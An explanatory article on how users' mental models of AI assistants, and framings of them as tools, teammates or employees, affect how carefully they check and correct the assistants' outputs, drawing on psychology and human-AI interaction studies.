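# How users' mental models of AI assistants affect the quality of their corrections

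## What a mental model is and how a correction can be judged

An AI assistant is a program, now usually a large language model with a chat window, that writes text, code or answers at a user's request. It makes mistakes, and the user is often the only person who can catch them. Researchers who study how people work with computers have therefore asked whether it matters what users think the assistant is and what they know about how it works. A correction here is anything a user does to fix an output, whether by editing it, rejecting it, telling the assistant what to change, or reporting the fault.

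Suppose two trustees of a charity, Ruth and Karim, each ask the same assistant to summarise the year's accounts and get the same draft. The total for spending is wrong, and one sentence thanks a foundation for a grant the charity never had. Ruth thinks of the assistant as a sort of spreadsheet. Spreadsheets add correctly, so she leaves the total alone. But everything in a spreadsheet comes from what somebody typed in, so when she can't find the grant in the accounts, she deletes the sentence. Karim thinks of the assistant as a junior colleague. Juniors make arithmetic mistakes, so he adds up the column again and corrects the total. It doesn't occur to him that a colleague would make up a grant, so he leaves the sentence in. He also writes a note asking the assistant to take more care with figures next year, which would be reasonable to tell a junior but is probably wasted on a program that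 starts each conversation afresh.

Ruth and Karim each have a mental model, a working idea of what a system is, what it can do and how it behaves, which a person uses to predict it. According to *What are mental models?*, an introductory page on the theory, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality to anticipate events. Donald Norman applied the idea to people using machines in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a chapter from 1983. He wrote that people form their models by using the machine, and that these models are usually not technically accurate but only have to be good enough to get a workable result.

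Norman watched people do sums on three types of pocket calculator. They pressed CLEAR, often several times, before every new problem, even on the two types that did not need clearing. Some knew they were overdoing it. The extra presses took almost no effort and spared them from remembering which type needed clearing. A user who answers every bad output by sending the same request again may be doing something similar, though repeating a request to an assistant is more harmful than repeating CLEAR.

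Philip Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, uses the term more broadly. On this theory, people reason by building a model of each possibility that fits what they know and drawing a conclusion from those models. Working memory limits how many models they can manage (more than three causes trouble), and they much prefer to think about just one. In one experiment, participants learned that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant were gourmets and that some of the gourmets were wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen drank wine, which does not follow. When the experimenters replaced the wine-drinkers with Italians, hardly anyone concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians, although the logic is identical. People looked for a counterexample when the conclusion was absurd but not when it was believable. The experiment did not involve computers, but it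 suggests why an assistant's plausible errors might be harder to catch than its silly ones.

### What the assistant is, and how it works

Ruth and Karim disagree about what kind of thing the assistant is, though they may know equally little or equally much about how it produces a sentence. Researchers often conflate these two matters under the term "mental model". In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies and found the concept fragmented. Some researchers asked how people think a system behaves or works inside, while others studied people's analogies and human-like images of it.

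Three framings of what the assistant is recur. Agent framing means thinking of the assistant, or presenting it, as someone with a role, intentions or responsibility, such as a teammate, an employee or a companion. Tool framing means thinking of it, or presenting it, as an instrument the user operates for a purpose. Machine framing explains it by the mechanism that produces its text, without considering what the text is useful for. Agent framing can include separate beliefs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) distinguishes the belief that an AI system acts on its own from the belief that it can feel. A user can easily believe that an assistant plans its work without believing that being scolded upsets it.

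Researchers usually divide mental models of how a system works into functional and structural ones. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) used this distinction in a study of a program that picks music. A listener with a functional model knows how to use the program, for instance that she can ask for artists similar to one she likes. A listener with a structural model also knows how the program decides that two artists are similar, which in this case depended partly on the words people use to describe their music. If the program plays something she dislikes, she has some idea which words to adjust. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to AI writing assistants and treats a structural model as including the functional one, so an experiment that compares the two is comparing users who know less with users who know more.

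A person can have a detailed picture of how a system works inside and be wrong in every detail. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore (a list of files for version-control software to leave out). That programmer may send confidential data to an outside company without knowing it. The mistake is a false belief about which files the agent can open, not about whether the agent is a colleague or a tool.

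Researchers cannot inspect a user's mental model directly. They can only build a conceptualisation of it from what the user says and does. Norman writes the user's model of a system *t* as *M(t)* and the researcher's conceptualisation of that model as *C(M(t))*. Kulesza and colleagues built theirs from six multiple-choice questions about which action would achieve some goal. They scored each right answer +1 and each wrong one −1, then multiplied by a confidence value from 1 to 4, so totals ran from −24 (certain and always wrong) to +24. Other researchers use interviews, drawings or tests of prediction. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues point out that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, which makes the results hard to compare.

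### Three stances towards a chess computer

Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offered an earlier, philosophical version of these framings by describing three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* works from the actual state of the hardware and the laws of nature. This would be hopeless for predicting a chess move, and people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that nothing will happen when you type because the computer is unplugged. Someone taking the *design stance* works from what each part is for and assumes that the parts do their jobs. A person who knows the program can then follow its instructions to work out its reply. Someone taking the *intentional stance* assumes that the computer has information and goals and is rational, and asks what the best move would be. Dennett thought that the best chess programs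 had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Dennett considered the choice among these stances practical and did not regard any of them as the correct one. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, based three short videos about language models on these stances. The video on models as machines used the physical stance and covered the causal mechanisms behind the text. The video on models as tools used the design stance and covered the tasks they suit. The video on models as companions used the intentional stance and presented them as having agency and intentions. These videos correspond to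 the machine, tool and agent framings above.

The pairing is useful but inexact for machine and agent framing. Dennett counted a computer's program as part of its design, and explanations of how a language model arrives at its next word don't refer to voltages, as an explanation from the physical stance would. Machine framing is therefore closer to a detailed design stance, and tool framing to a coarse one. Agent framing usually assumes more than the intentional stance requires. Dennett needed only rationality, perception and action, and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". Karim, who thought of the assistant as a junior colleague, also assumed it had a conscience about inventing grants and a memory that would last until next year, and those assumptions misled him.

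Dennett also observed that when people behave unexpectedly, we first suppose that they had not heard, did not know something, or wanted something else, and we doubt that they are rational only much later. A user who takes the same attitude to an assistant would respond to an error by looking for a misunderstanding and explaining the request again. This is often the right repair, because the assistant lacked some context. It won't help when the error comes from a limitation of the system. Google PAIR, the group behind Google's guidebook for designers of AI products, gives the example of a photo-tagging app that finds pictures of a friend, as a person would, but misses some that show her from the back. A user would tell a human helper more about the friend, but there is no particular reason to expect this to work with the app.

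### The steps of a correction

A correction has several steps, and a mental model might help at one and do harm at another. The user checks the output and decides whether to accept it. A user who rejects it diagnoses what went wrong and puts the correction into words, which the system then acts on. Some corrections skip the later steps. Ruth deleted a sentence herself, so she didn't have to write an instruction that the assistant could misread.

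Corrections go wrong at each of these points. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants. One described checking as a gut check of the overall structure, and also recalled asking again and getting an apology followed by the same answer. Careful phrasing would not have helped with the errors that the gut check missed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a draft has ten faults. The user notices six, diagnoses four of those correctly and describes three clearly, and the assistant repairs two. Perfect wording could lead to at most one more repair, and it could not help with the four faults the user never noticed.

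So a claim that some framing "improves corrections" is hard to assess until one knows which step the researchers measured, and with what.

For checking, the common measures are precision and recall. Say a reviewer flags 10 passages in a document that contains 15 real errors, and 6 of the flagged passages are among the 15. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, 6 out of 10, or 0.6. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer flagged, 6 out of 15, or 0.4. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

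F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.48

F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If the document has 100 passages and a lazy reviewer flags all of them, recall is 1.0 and precision is 0.15. Their ordinary average would be 0.58, but F1 is 0.26. F1 counts every error alike, so it would be the same whether the nine errors that the more careful reviewer missed were stray commas or invented grants.

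For the decision to accept, the measures are over-reliance, which is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting or needlessly changing an output that is right. Say a user sees 20 answers, of which 8 are wrong, and deals with them like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Right answers | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Over-reliance is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and under-reliance is 3 out of 12, or 25%. The 25% looks fairly good only on its own, because this user accepted 75% of the wrong answers as well as 75% of the right ones. Whether an answer was right made no difference to its chances of being accepted, so the user would have done as well by accepting 75% of answers at random.

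Suppose a warning label makes the same user more suspicious, and they now accept half of everything: 4 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. Over-reliance has fallen from 75% to 50%, but under-reliance has doubled, and the user still cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A user who rejects all 20 answers reduces over-reliance to zero but also loses 12 good answers. A drop in acceptance shows better judgement only if it falls disproportionately on wrong answers, and overall acceptance figures alone cannot show whether it did.

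The choice of denominator also matters. In a pilot for their experiment, Rismani and colleagues calculated the share of *accepted* suggestions that contained errors. For the user in the table, that share would be 6 out of 15, or 40%, while over-reliance is 75% for the same decisions. The share also depends on the quality of the assistant. If only 2 answers in 20 were wrong and the user still accepted three quarters of all answers, it would fall to about 10% even though the user had not changed. Rismani and colleagues planted errors at a fixed frequency, so they could reasonably compare their own groups with each other, but comparing their percentages with those from a different assistant would be harder to justify.

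There is no such arithmetic for the wording. Sharma and colleagues took four qualities of good feedback from research in education and psychology. Good feedback is *goal-referenced*, meaning that it refers to what the work is supposed to achieve. It is *actionable*, or specific, in saying what to change and how. It is *clearly articulated*, so the receiver does not have to guess what it means. It also *continues over time*, through revisions and new attempts. "Improve the flow", a kind of instruction that came up in the interviews, lacks most of these qualities. Karim could have written: "The trustees will compare this summary with the accounts. The spending total in the second paragraph does not match the table. Add up the column again and change only that total." He would then have to read the next version and tell the assistant what still did not fit.

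These qualities describe only the form of a correction, so a user who gives clear, specific, goal-referenced instructions to replace a right figure with a wrong one would score well. Researchers also developed the standard for teachers and learners, and a learner retains what the teacher said. Sharma and colleagues defend applying it to conversational assistants because these imitate human conversation, so users will judge them by human expectations. That is a fair argument about users, but it means the standard partly assumes that the user treats the assistant as an agent. By that standard, a user who abandons a muddled conversation and starts a new one has broken off the feedback. Yet Sharma and colleagues also cite evidence that language models commit to early guesses and recover poorly as the user adds clarifications. For someone who thinks of the assistant as a machine, starting again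 with a better request may be the correction.

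## Calling the system a tool, a teammate or an employee, and how closely people check its work

How carefully people check a document may depend on whose work they think it is. Most people reread a letter more closely when they are about to sign it than when they are passing it on for a colleague. If people treat AI output the same way, an employer who introduces an AI system as a member of staff could make them less likely to catch its errors, even if the output is the same.

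Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, explain how this might happen. Research on accountability has found that people examine information more thoroughly when they expect someone to judge their decision. A manager who drafts a budget with a tool regards the result as her own work, so she expects to be blamed for mistakes and checks for them. When an employee drafts the same budget, she is supervising, and the blame seems to fall first on the employee. This makes some sense with a human employee, who has a reason to be careful because they could lose a bonus or a job, but an AI system has nothing to lose. Wiles and colleagues call the result an "accountability wedge", in which the manager feels that the system is responsible but nobody can discipline it. One manager they interviewed said of an AI error that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

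In one invented example, an AI employee called Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders and writes a memo recommending whether to approve, reject or hold each payment. A human manager has to sign before the firm pays, so the decision is formally hers. But if she has got used to signing whatever the memo recommends, her signature gives the firm little protection against the memo's mistakes.

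This account does not fit Ruth, who trusted her assistant's total because she thought of it as a sort of spreadsheet. Wiles and colleagues expect people to check a spreadsheet's output because they will be held responsible for it. Both reactions are plausible, since a label can change which errors a person expects and how much she would feel at fault for missing them. These two effects may work against each other.

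It is also unclear whether working with AI makes people feel less responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that it makes them feel more responsible. In its first study, participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague. That comparison doesn't show how the AI's label affects responsibility. People might feel more responsible when working with an AI than with a person, but still feel less responsible when their employer calls the AI an employee rather than a tool.

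The designers and developers interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) found it harder to tell who was responsible once they treated a language model as a teammate. One said that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". But this made them warier, and they described delaying, restricting or avoiding the use of such systems. They were more comfortable with an AI teammate for brainstorming, where nothing was final. A manager whose team already includes an AI employee may not be able to delay, restrict or avoid using it.

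### Documents by ALEX-3, by Alex and by a tool

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their firm lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a similar chart of who does which work. About a week later, the researchers invited everyone back for an experiment. The analysis covers the 813 of 857 participants who passed an attention check.

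Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field was given the same set of documents, but the researchers randomly assigned each person one of three introductions. One group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

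The researchers measured how well managers checked the documents using F1, which combines precision and recall. They also asked managers to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the firm's leadership, and whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when the request carried no penalty, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. A manager who requested a further review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half.

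On average the labels made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. F1 was 0.48 in the tool group and within 0.01 of that in the other two. The result that has attracted attention concerns only the managers whose firms already list AI agents on a chart:

| Firms with AI agents on a chart | AI tool | Change with AI employee | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.44 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
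| Recall | 0.37 | −0.07 | +0.05 |
| Requested further review, with tickets at stake | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points | (no AI system) |

F1 fell by about 16%. In terms of recall, these managers caught about 37 of every 100 planted errors when they believed a tool had produced the draft and about 30 when they believed ALEX-3 had. That is a substantial loss, but they missed about 63 even with the tool label.

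In the other firms the AI-employee label changed F1 by +0.015. Weighting the two kinds of firm by their share of the survey gives

0.77 × 0.015 + 0.23 × (−0.069) ≈ −0.004,

which matches the average effect that the researchers plotted. They explain the difference by credibility. To a manager whose firm has never put an AI agent on a chart, "AI employee" is just a phrase in a survey. To one whose firm has, it describes an arrangement she already works with.

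These managers wanted a second reviewer more, and their confidence in signing off did not rise, which counts against the simpler explanation that they thought ALEX-3 did good work. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles described their attitude as "it's already not my job". She also imagined someone who names a spreadsheet Steve and ends up convinced that Steve made the mistake. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that people at one firm in the interviews already talk this way about an agent called Kevin, asking why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong.

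The extra requests for review are harder to interpret. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describing them as "passing the buck". But average recall was well below 50%, so a manager who asked for help would usually have been right to do so. Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers asked for review when they had done badly and not when they had done well. In firms with AI agents on a chart, roughly half of managers chose correctly without the AI-employee label, and the label raised that share by about 17 percentage points. These managers checked the work less well but were better at recognising when someone else should look at it. Whether a firm gains or loses depends on whether the second reviewer is more careful.

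### How far to trust the subgroup

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomly choose which firms put AI agents on their organizational charts. Comparing labels within those firms is still a fair experiment, but the chart may not be why the label mattered, because these firms also differ from the others in other ways. For instance, 31% of them have more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17% of the others.

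Their managers were also more likely than managers elsewhere to report that the firm presents AI as a tool (76% against 56%), as a teammate (51% against 24%), and as something it discourages people from using (18% against 9%). This is a strange combination of answers. Large firms may send mixed messages, or some respondents may tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, in which case the subgroup partly consists of people who agree easily. Wiles and colleagues did test whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or firm size could account for their result, and none reproduced the whole pattern.

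The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 187 people, or about 62 for each label. F1 is available only for the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents, which leaves about 55 for each label.

With groups of that size, chance matters a good deal, and the draft's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the more usual 95%. The draft also reports how much the effect of the AI-employee label *differed* between firms with and without AI agents on a chart, which is the comparison that the credibility argument needs. For F1 this difference was −0.084, with a standard error of 0.039 (the standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another). The 95% interval is therefore

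−0.084 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about −0.16 to −0.01.

This interval only just excludes zero. The same calculation for requests for further review gives an interval from about 8 to 42 points, which is much more convincing. For the responsibility that managers assigned to themselves, the interval runs from about −20 points to just above zero. So the evidence is weakest for the change in responsibility, which is supposed to explain the other two results.

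An experiment this noisy would also have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference in F1 only if that difference were about 0.11 or larger. When researchers find a significant effect smaller than that, chance has often exaggerated it. A repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller drop in checking, if any.

Whether the researchers chose this subgroup in advance also matters, because anyone who looks at enough subgroups will probably find a difference in one of them by chance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the trial three days before the experiment began and planned for about 260 people per label. The public part of the registration lists error detection and requests for review among the main outcomes but doesn't mention organisation charts or perceived responsibility, and the full analysis plan is not public. The draft places the fieldwork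 in January 2025, but the registered dates are in January 2026 and the university's ethics board approved the trial in December 2025, so the draft's year is almost certainly a mistake.

The introductions differed in more than the drafter's name. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Six months with no mention of trouble could have made managers check less carefully. But Alex, the human, had also been there for six months, and managers did not check Alex's drafts any less carefully. This counts against tenure as the explanation and rules out the idea that the word "employee" always makes people careless. Tenure could still have played a part, since six good months might reassure people more about software than about a recent hire.

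One of the checks for other explanations also casts doubt on the idea that a shift in responsibility is enough to weaken checking. At firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI-employee label moved about 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI system, a clearly significant shift, and about 6 points off the manager, though the second figure is less certain. Yet F1 (+0.005) and requests for further review barely changed at those firms. The shift may have been too small to matter, or the label may affect blame and attention separately.

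All these figures come from a draft marked preliminary and dated 13 March 2026. HCAMag describes a version published in July with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, and reports the same 16% for the same subgroup.

Some accounts for a wider audience don't mention that the drop in errors caught holds only for some managers. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose research institute employs most of the researchers, for example, summarises Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, as finding that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee. The 18% is probably the fall in recall, whereas the 16% is the fall in F1. Rogelberg adds that participants given an AI employee worried more about losing their jobs and trusted their firms less over AI, but the draft shows no effect of the label on job insecurity.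 The link comes from the earlier survey, in which managers whose leaders talk about AI as a teammate or employee reported more worry and distrust. That talk may cause the worry, or it may be more common at firms that are already replacing people.

### Employees whom managers don't coach

A supervisor who finds a mistake would normally tell the person who made it. Wiles and colleagues asked managers whether they would be willing to coach the drafter or give it feedback. When the drafter was labeled a tool, 84% said yes. Labeling it a human raised this by 8 percentage points. Labeling it an AI employee raised it by less than 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The result was much the same at firms that list AI agents on their organizational chart.

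Managers also treated the two kinds of employee differently on delegation. They were 23 points more likely to recommend giving at least some decision-making authority to an assistant like Alex than to one like the AI tool. For ALEX-3, the increase over the AI tool was about 6 points and not significant. So the AI-employee label did not make managers see the system as a junior colleague. At some firms, it seems to have given them a reason to check its work less, without the habit of training that comes with supervising a person.

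Willingness stated in a survey only weakly predicts what people do, and with 84% already willing, there was little room for an increase. It is also unclear whether managers should coach an AI system as they would coach Alex. Karim's note asking the assistant to take more care next year was coaching of this kind, and it probably did no good.

### Leaving it to the other one

Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for putting in less effort because someone else seems to share the task. In 2023 Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin looked for it in people who worked with a robot. Participants searched images for defects, either alone or believing that a robot had already inspected the same images. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people working alone found about four in five defects, while those paired with the robot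 found about three in five.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of the images they uncovered. Both said that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. Apparently the people paired with the robot looked in the right places but took in less of what was there. Their worse performance is hard to explain by a loss of felt responsibility, since they still reported feeling responsible. An employer could not have spotted the problem by timing the inspectors or by asking them.

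Managers in the Wiles experiment may have had a similar blind spot. Those who saw the AI-employee label agreed less than the tool group that knowing the source had affected how they reviewed the documents.

Cymek, quoted by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, suggested that people can lose motivation in a team because each person's contribution is less visible. But the experiment compared having a robot partner with having none, so it did not test what would happen if the same robot were called a tool. People who believe a competent inspector has already checked the images also have good reason to expect fewer defects.

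How a partner is presented seems to affect people's effort in some settings. In *Perceived Teammate Identity and Cooperative Behavior in Hybrid Human–Artificial Agent Teams*, Getu, Ivanova-Stenzel and colleagues (2026) measured compensatory effort, the extra work people do to make up for their teammates. Participants did about a third less of it when artificial teammates had human-like cues than when they were clearly labeled as artificial. The gap appeared under both payment schemes tested. The researchers attribute it to people getting less satisfaction from helping a teammate who seems human. Making up for a weak teammate is similar to repairing an assistant's work, though it is not the same as finding errors in a draft.

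People don't always loaf when a language model joins their group. In *Generative AI as a Teammate*, by Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 28 people in groups of four brainstormed with a language model in a chat application. Some left the thinking to the model, but most used it to extend and refine their own ideas. The study provides little evidence about how closely people check a model's work, because it had only seven groups and the task had no right answers.

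Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes two experiments that test the effect of the label. In the first, 400 participants screened venture capital investments with an AI system presented as either an analytical tool or a collaborative teammate. The conclusion, given in the full title, is that human-like framing induces social loafing. Nosratabadi also examined whether the label works by making people see the AI as more of an agent, rather than by shifting responsibility as Wiles and colleagues propose, and whether the label matters more for subjective tasks. The published description gives the designs but no effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the Wiles result but doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to worry about.

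A larger experiment by Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) measured trust and tone instead. The researchers had 778 people work in real time with a commercial language model, which they presented as either a tool or a teammate. *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate* reports that participants trusted the teammate significantly more and wrote to it in a more positive tone. The researchers count this in favour of the teammate label, since trust and good feeling make people more willing to work with a system. When people need to check the system's work, though, more trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it.

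### Labels that don't take

Sometimes a label changes nothing because people don't believe it. In *Working With AI*, Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine a day's work in recruitment or research with help from an assistant. Of the 217 people in the final sample, about 150 read about an AI, described as either a tool or a teammate, and the rest read about a human. Those who read about an AI then rated it on a scale from 1 (a tool) to 100 (a teammate). Both groups rated it closer to a tool, with an average of 27.7 in the tool group and 30.6 in the teammate group, a difference chance could easily produce.

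Hoffmann and colleagues suggest several reasons. Their teammate scenario left out emotion, which people may expect of a teammate. Participants read about a working day rather than living through one. Many probably already had a settled view of what AI is, which a few paragraphs were unlikely to change.

The researchers then ignored the labels and compared participants by their own ratings. People who saw the AI as more of a teammate also felt more team cohesion with it, with a very high correlation of 0.80. But the teammate questionnaire asked whether "the AI and I together form a social unit", and the cohesion questionnaire asked whether the participant had a good relationship with the AI. These questions are so similar that we would expect the answers to agree. The correlation can't show that calling an AI a teammate would bring a team closer.

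Presenting an AI to workers as a teammate can have different consequences from workers seeing it that way themselves. Employees who already see the AI they use as a teammate tend to credit it with more of a mind and to find it more useful. Students who read that a new AI was a "teammate" and not a "tool" also credited it with more of a mind, which raised their opinion of it. Apart from this effect, though, the label lowered how useful and how easy to deal with they expected the AI to be. These findings suggest that a label can backfire when it clashes with someone's own view, but they concern whether people accept a system and do not show how well they check it.

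The distinction may help explain the Wiles result. Managers at firms with AI agents on an organization chart could have found "AI employee" believable because they already partly saw AI that way. The experiment does not test this directly. Wiles and colleagues asked managers afterwards who had drafted the documents, and 89% of the AI-employee group answered correctly, against 76% of the tool group. Most managers therefore remembered the label, but a person can remember that ALEX-3 is supposed to be an employee and still think of it as software.

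### Making someone answer for the work

If the teammate label weakens checking by blurring who is responsible for mistakes, then making responsibility clear should help. Nosratabadi's second experiment tested this. Another 400 people moderated online content, again with an AI presented as a tool or as a teammate, and half of each group worked under high accountability and half under low. The results would support this explanation only if high accountability shrank the gap between the two labels, rather than just making everyone more careful.

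Being watched by a colleague can also make people feel accountable. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who programmed with a human partner as well as an AI felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them, and less of their code came from the AI. The effect was strongest when both partners could see each other's prompts and the replies. One participant did not want to be "looked down upon by being reliant on AI". The effect seemed weaker in a pair who hardly spoke to each other. However, people who use less AI-written code don't necessarily catch more of its errors, since an embarrassed programmer may reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

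Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give every AI agent a named human owner, set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions, and prevent requests for a second review from replacing the first. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises treating AI agents less like new technology and more like employees, by which Fuller means giving them defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability, with humans responsible for oversight. The two sources almost entirely agree on who should answer for the work, but differ over whether the word "employee" is safe to use. For most of the managers in the Wiles experiment, the word made no measurable difference to how well they checked.

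## Believing the assistant has a mind, and accepting its wrong answers

What people call an assistant reveals little about what they think goes on inside it. Someone who always calls her assistant a tool may still feel that it understands her. Many writers on AI ethics worry that anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to something that isn't human, leads users to accept answers they ought to check. The worry is plausible, since people often take a friend's word for things, but it treats several different beliefs as one. Much of the evidence also concerns only how much people trust an assistant, not how well they tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

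### Why an assistant seems to have a mind

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that anthropomorphism has three sources. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they draw on that knowledge when something behaves somewhat like a human. They also want to explain and predict what happens around them, and they want company. On this account, Karim would be especially likely to think of his assistant as a person just after it got the total wrong, because he needs an explanation and "it was careless" comes to mind most easily.

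Users can come to believe an assistant has a mind within minutes. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with an OpenAI model for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as humanlike, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. Yet when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

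So the 75% may partly reflect how the question was asked. People who had never wondered whether the chatbot was conscious had to choose a point on a five-point scale, and many chose one that attributed some consciousness to it. When Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100, 43% chose 1 and the median was 6.

Designers can strengthen the impression that an assistant has a mind through its name, picture or writing style. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot that discussed investments and found that writing style did more than the name or photo to make it seem human. But all the design differences together explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings. Writing in the first person may contribute, since people use phrases like "I think" to report their thoughts, but the experiment varied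 the style as a whole and can't isolate the effect of the first person.

What people read about AI may matter too, although anthropomorphic wording seems to matter less than its critics suppose. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewrote published articles in an anthropomorphic version, in which nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and a non-anthropomorphic version, in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants gave their opinions before and after reading, for instance on whether the user, the developer or the AI system is most to blame for a harm. The analysis suggested that the wording had little or no effect. A separate group's opinions shifted substantially after they read openly alarming articles about AI, so a single sitting was long enough to change people's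 minds. However, the study measured opinions about AI's place in society, and a reader could come to believe that language models have thoughts without changing any of those opinions.

### More human, but not more trusted

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested whether making a chatbot seem more human would make people trust it more, in a study of another 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human emoji and a name (Alex, in English), wrote informally, replied at varying speeds and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts. People rated the first version about 0.4 points more humanlike than the second on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

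To measure trust, the researchers gave each participant 100 points worth real money. Participants could send any number of them to the chatbot, the researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the chatbot decided how much to give back. People sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out anything but a small difference. However, they wrote more messages to the most humanlike version.

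Participants in this game knew that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points, so the points they sent it measured how much they trusted it to be generous. They did not have to judge whether its answers were true. The researchers also asked people directly how much they trusted the chatbot and its information, and overall those ratings did not rise either. However, the conversation was about favourite foods, which gave the chatbot few chances to be wrong.

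The averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked humanlike but did not behave sociably. However, only about 100 people in each country used each version, and the researchers call these comparisons exploratory. Comparing three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries also takes 108 comparisons, and about five would be significant by chance if the design had no effect anywhere. It seems safer to conclude that humanlike design does not raise trust everywhere than that it raises trust in Brazil.

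In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants tasks with right answers, such as predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, participants read the predictions of one or more AI advisers, each of which was right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. When a panel of three advisers gave explanations in a more humanlike tone, people in some tasks saw the advisers as more useful and as having more agency. The tone did not change participants' performance on average. People relied too much on the advisers when the whole panel agreed, and a single dissenting adviser weakened the pressure to conform.

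### Clever, or able to feel

People can find an assistant more human without trusting it more, probably because "human" covers at least two things. When psychologists ask people to rate the minds of animals, babies and machines, the ratings fall into two groups. One is intelligence, which includes reasoning, planning and remembering, and the other is experience, the capacity to feel things such as pleasure, fear or guilt. A friendly tone and an emoji mainly make an assistant seem more capable of feeling, while someone who wants her accounts summarised correctly mostly cares about its intelligence.

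Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied something close to these two qualities separately. They instructed a chatbot to be more or less warm and more or less competent, and 58 people, mostly students, rated it on seven-point scales. Going from the lowest to the highest level of competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by only 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points, but competence made no significant difference.

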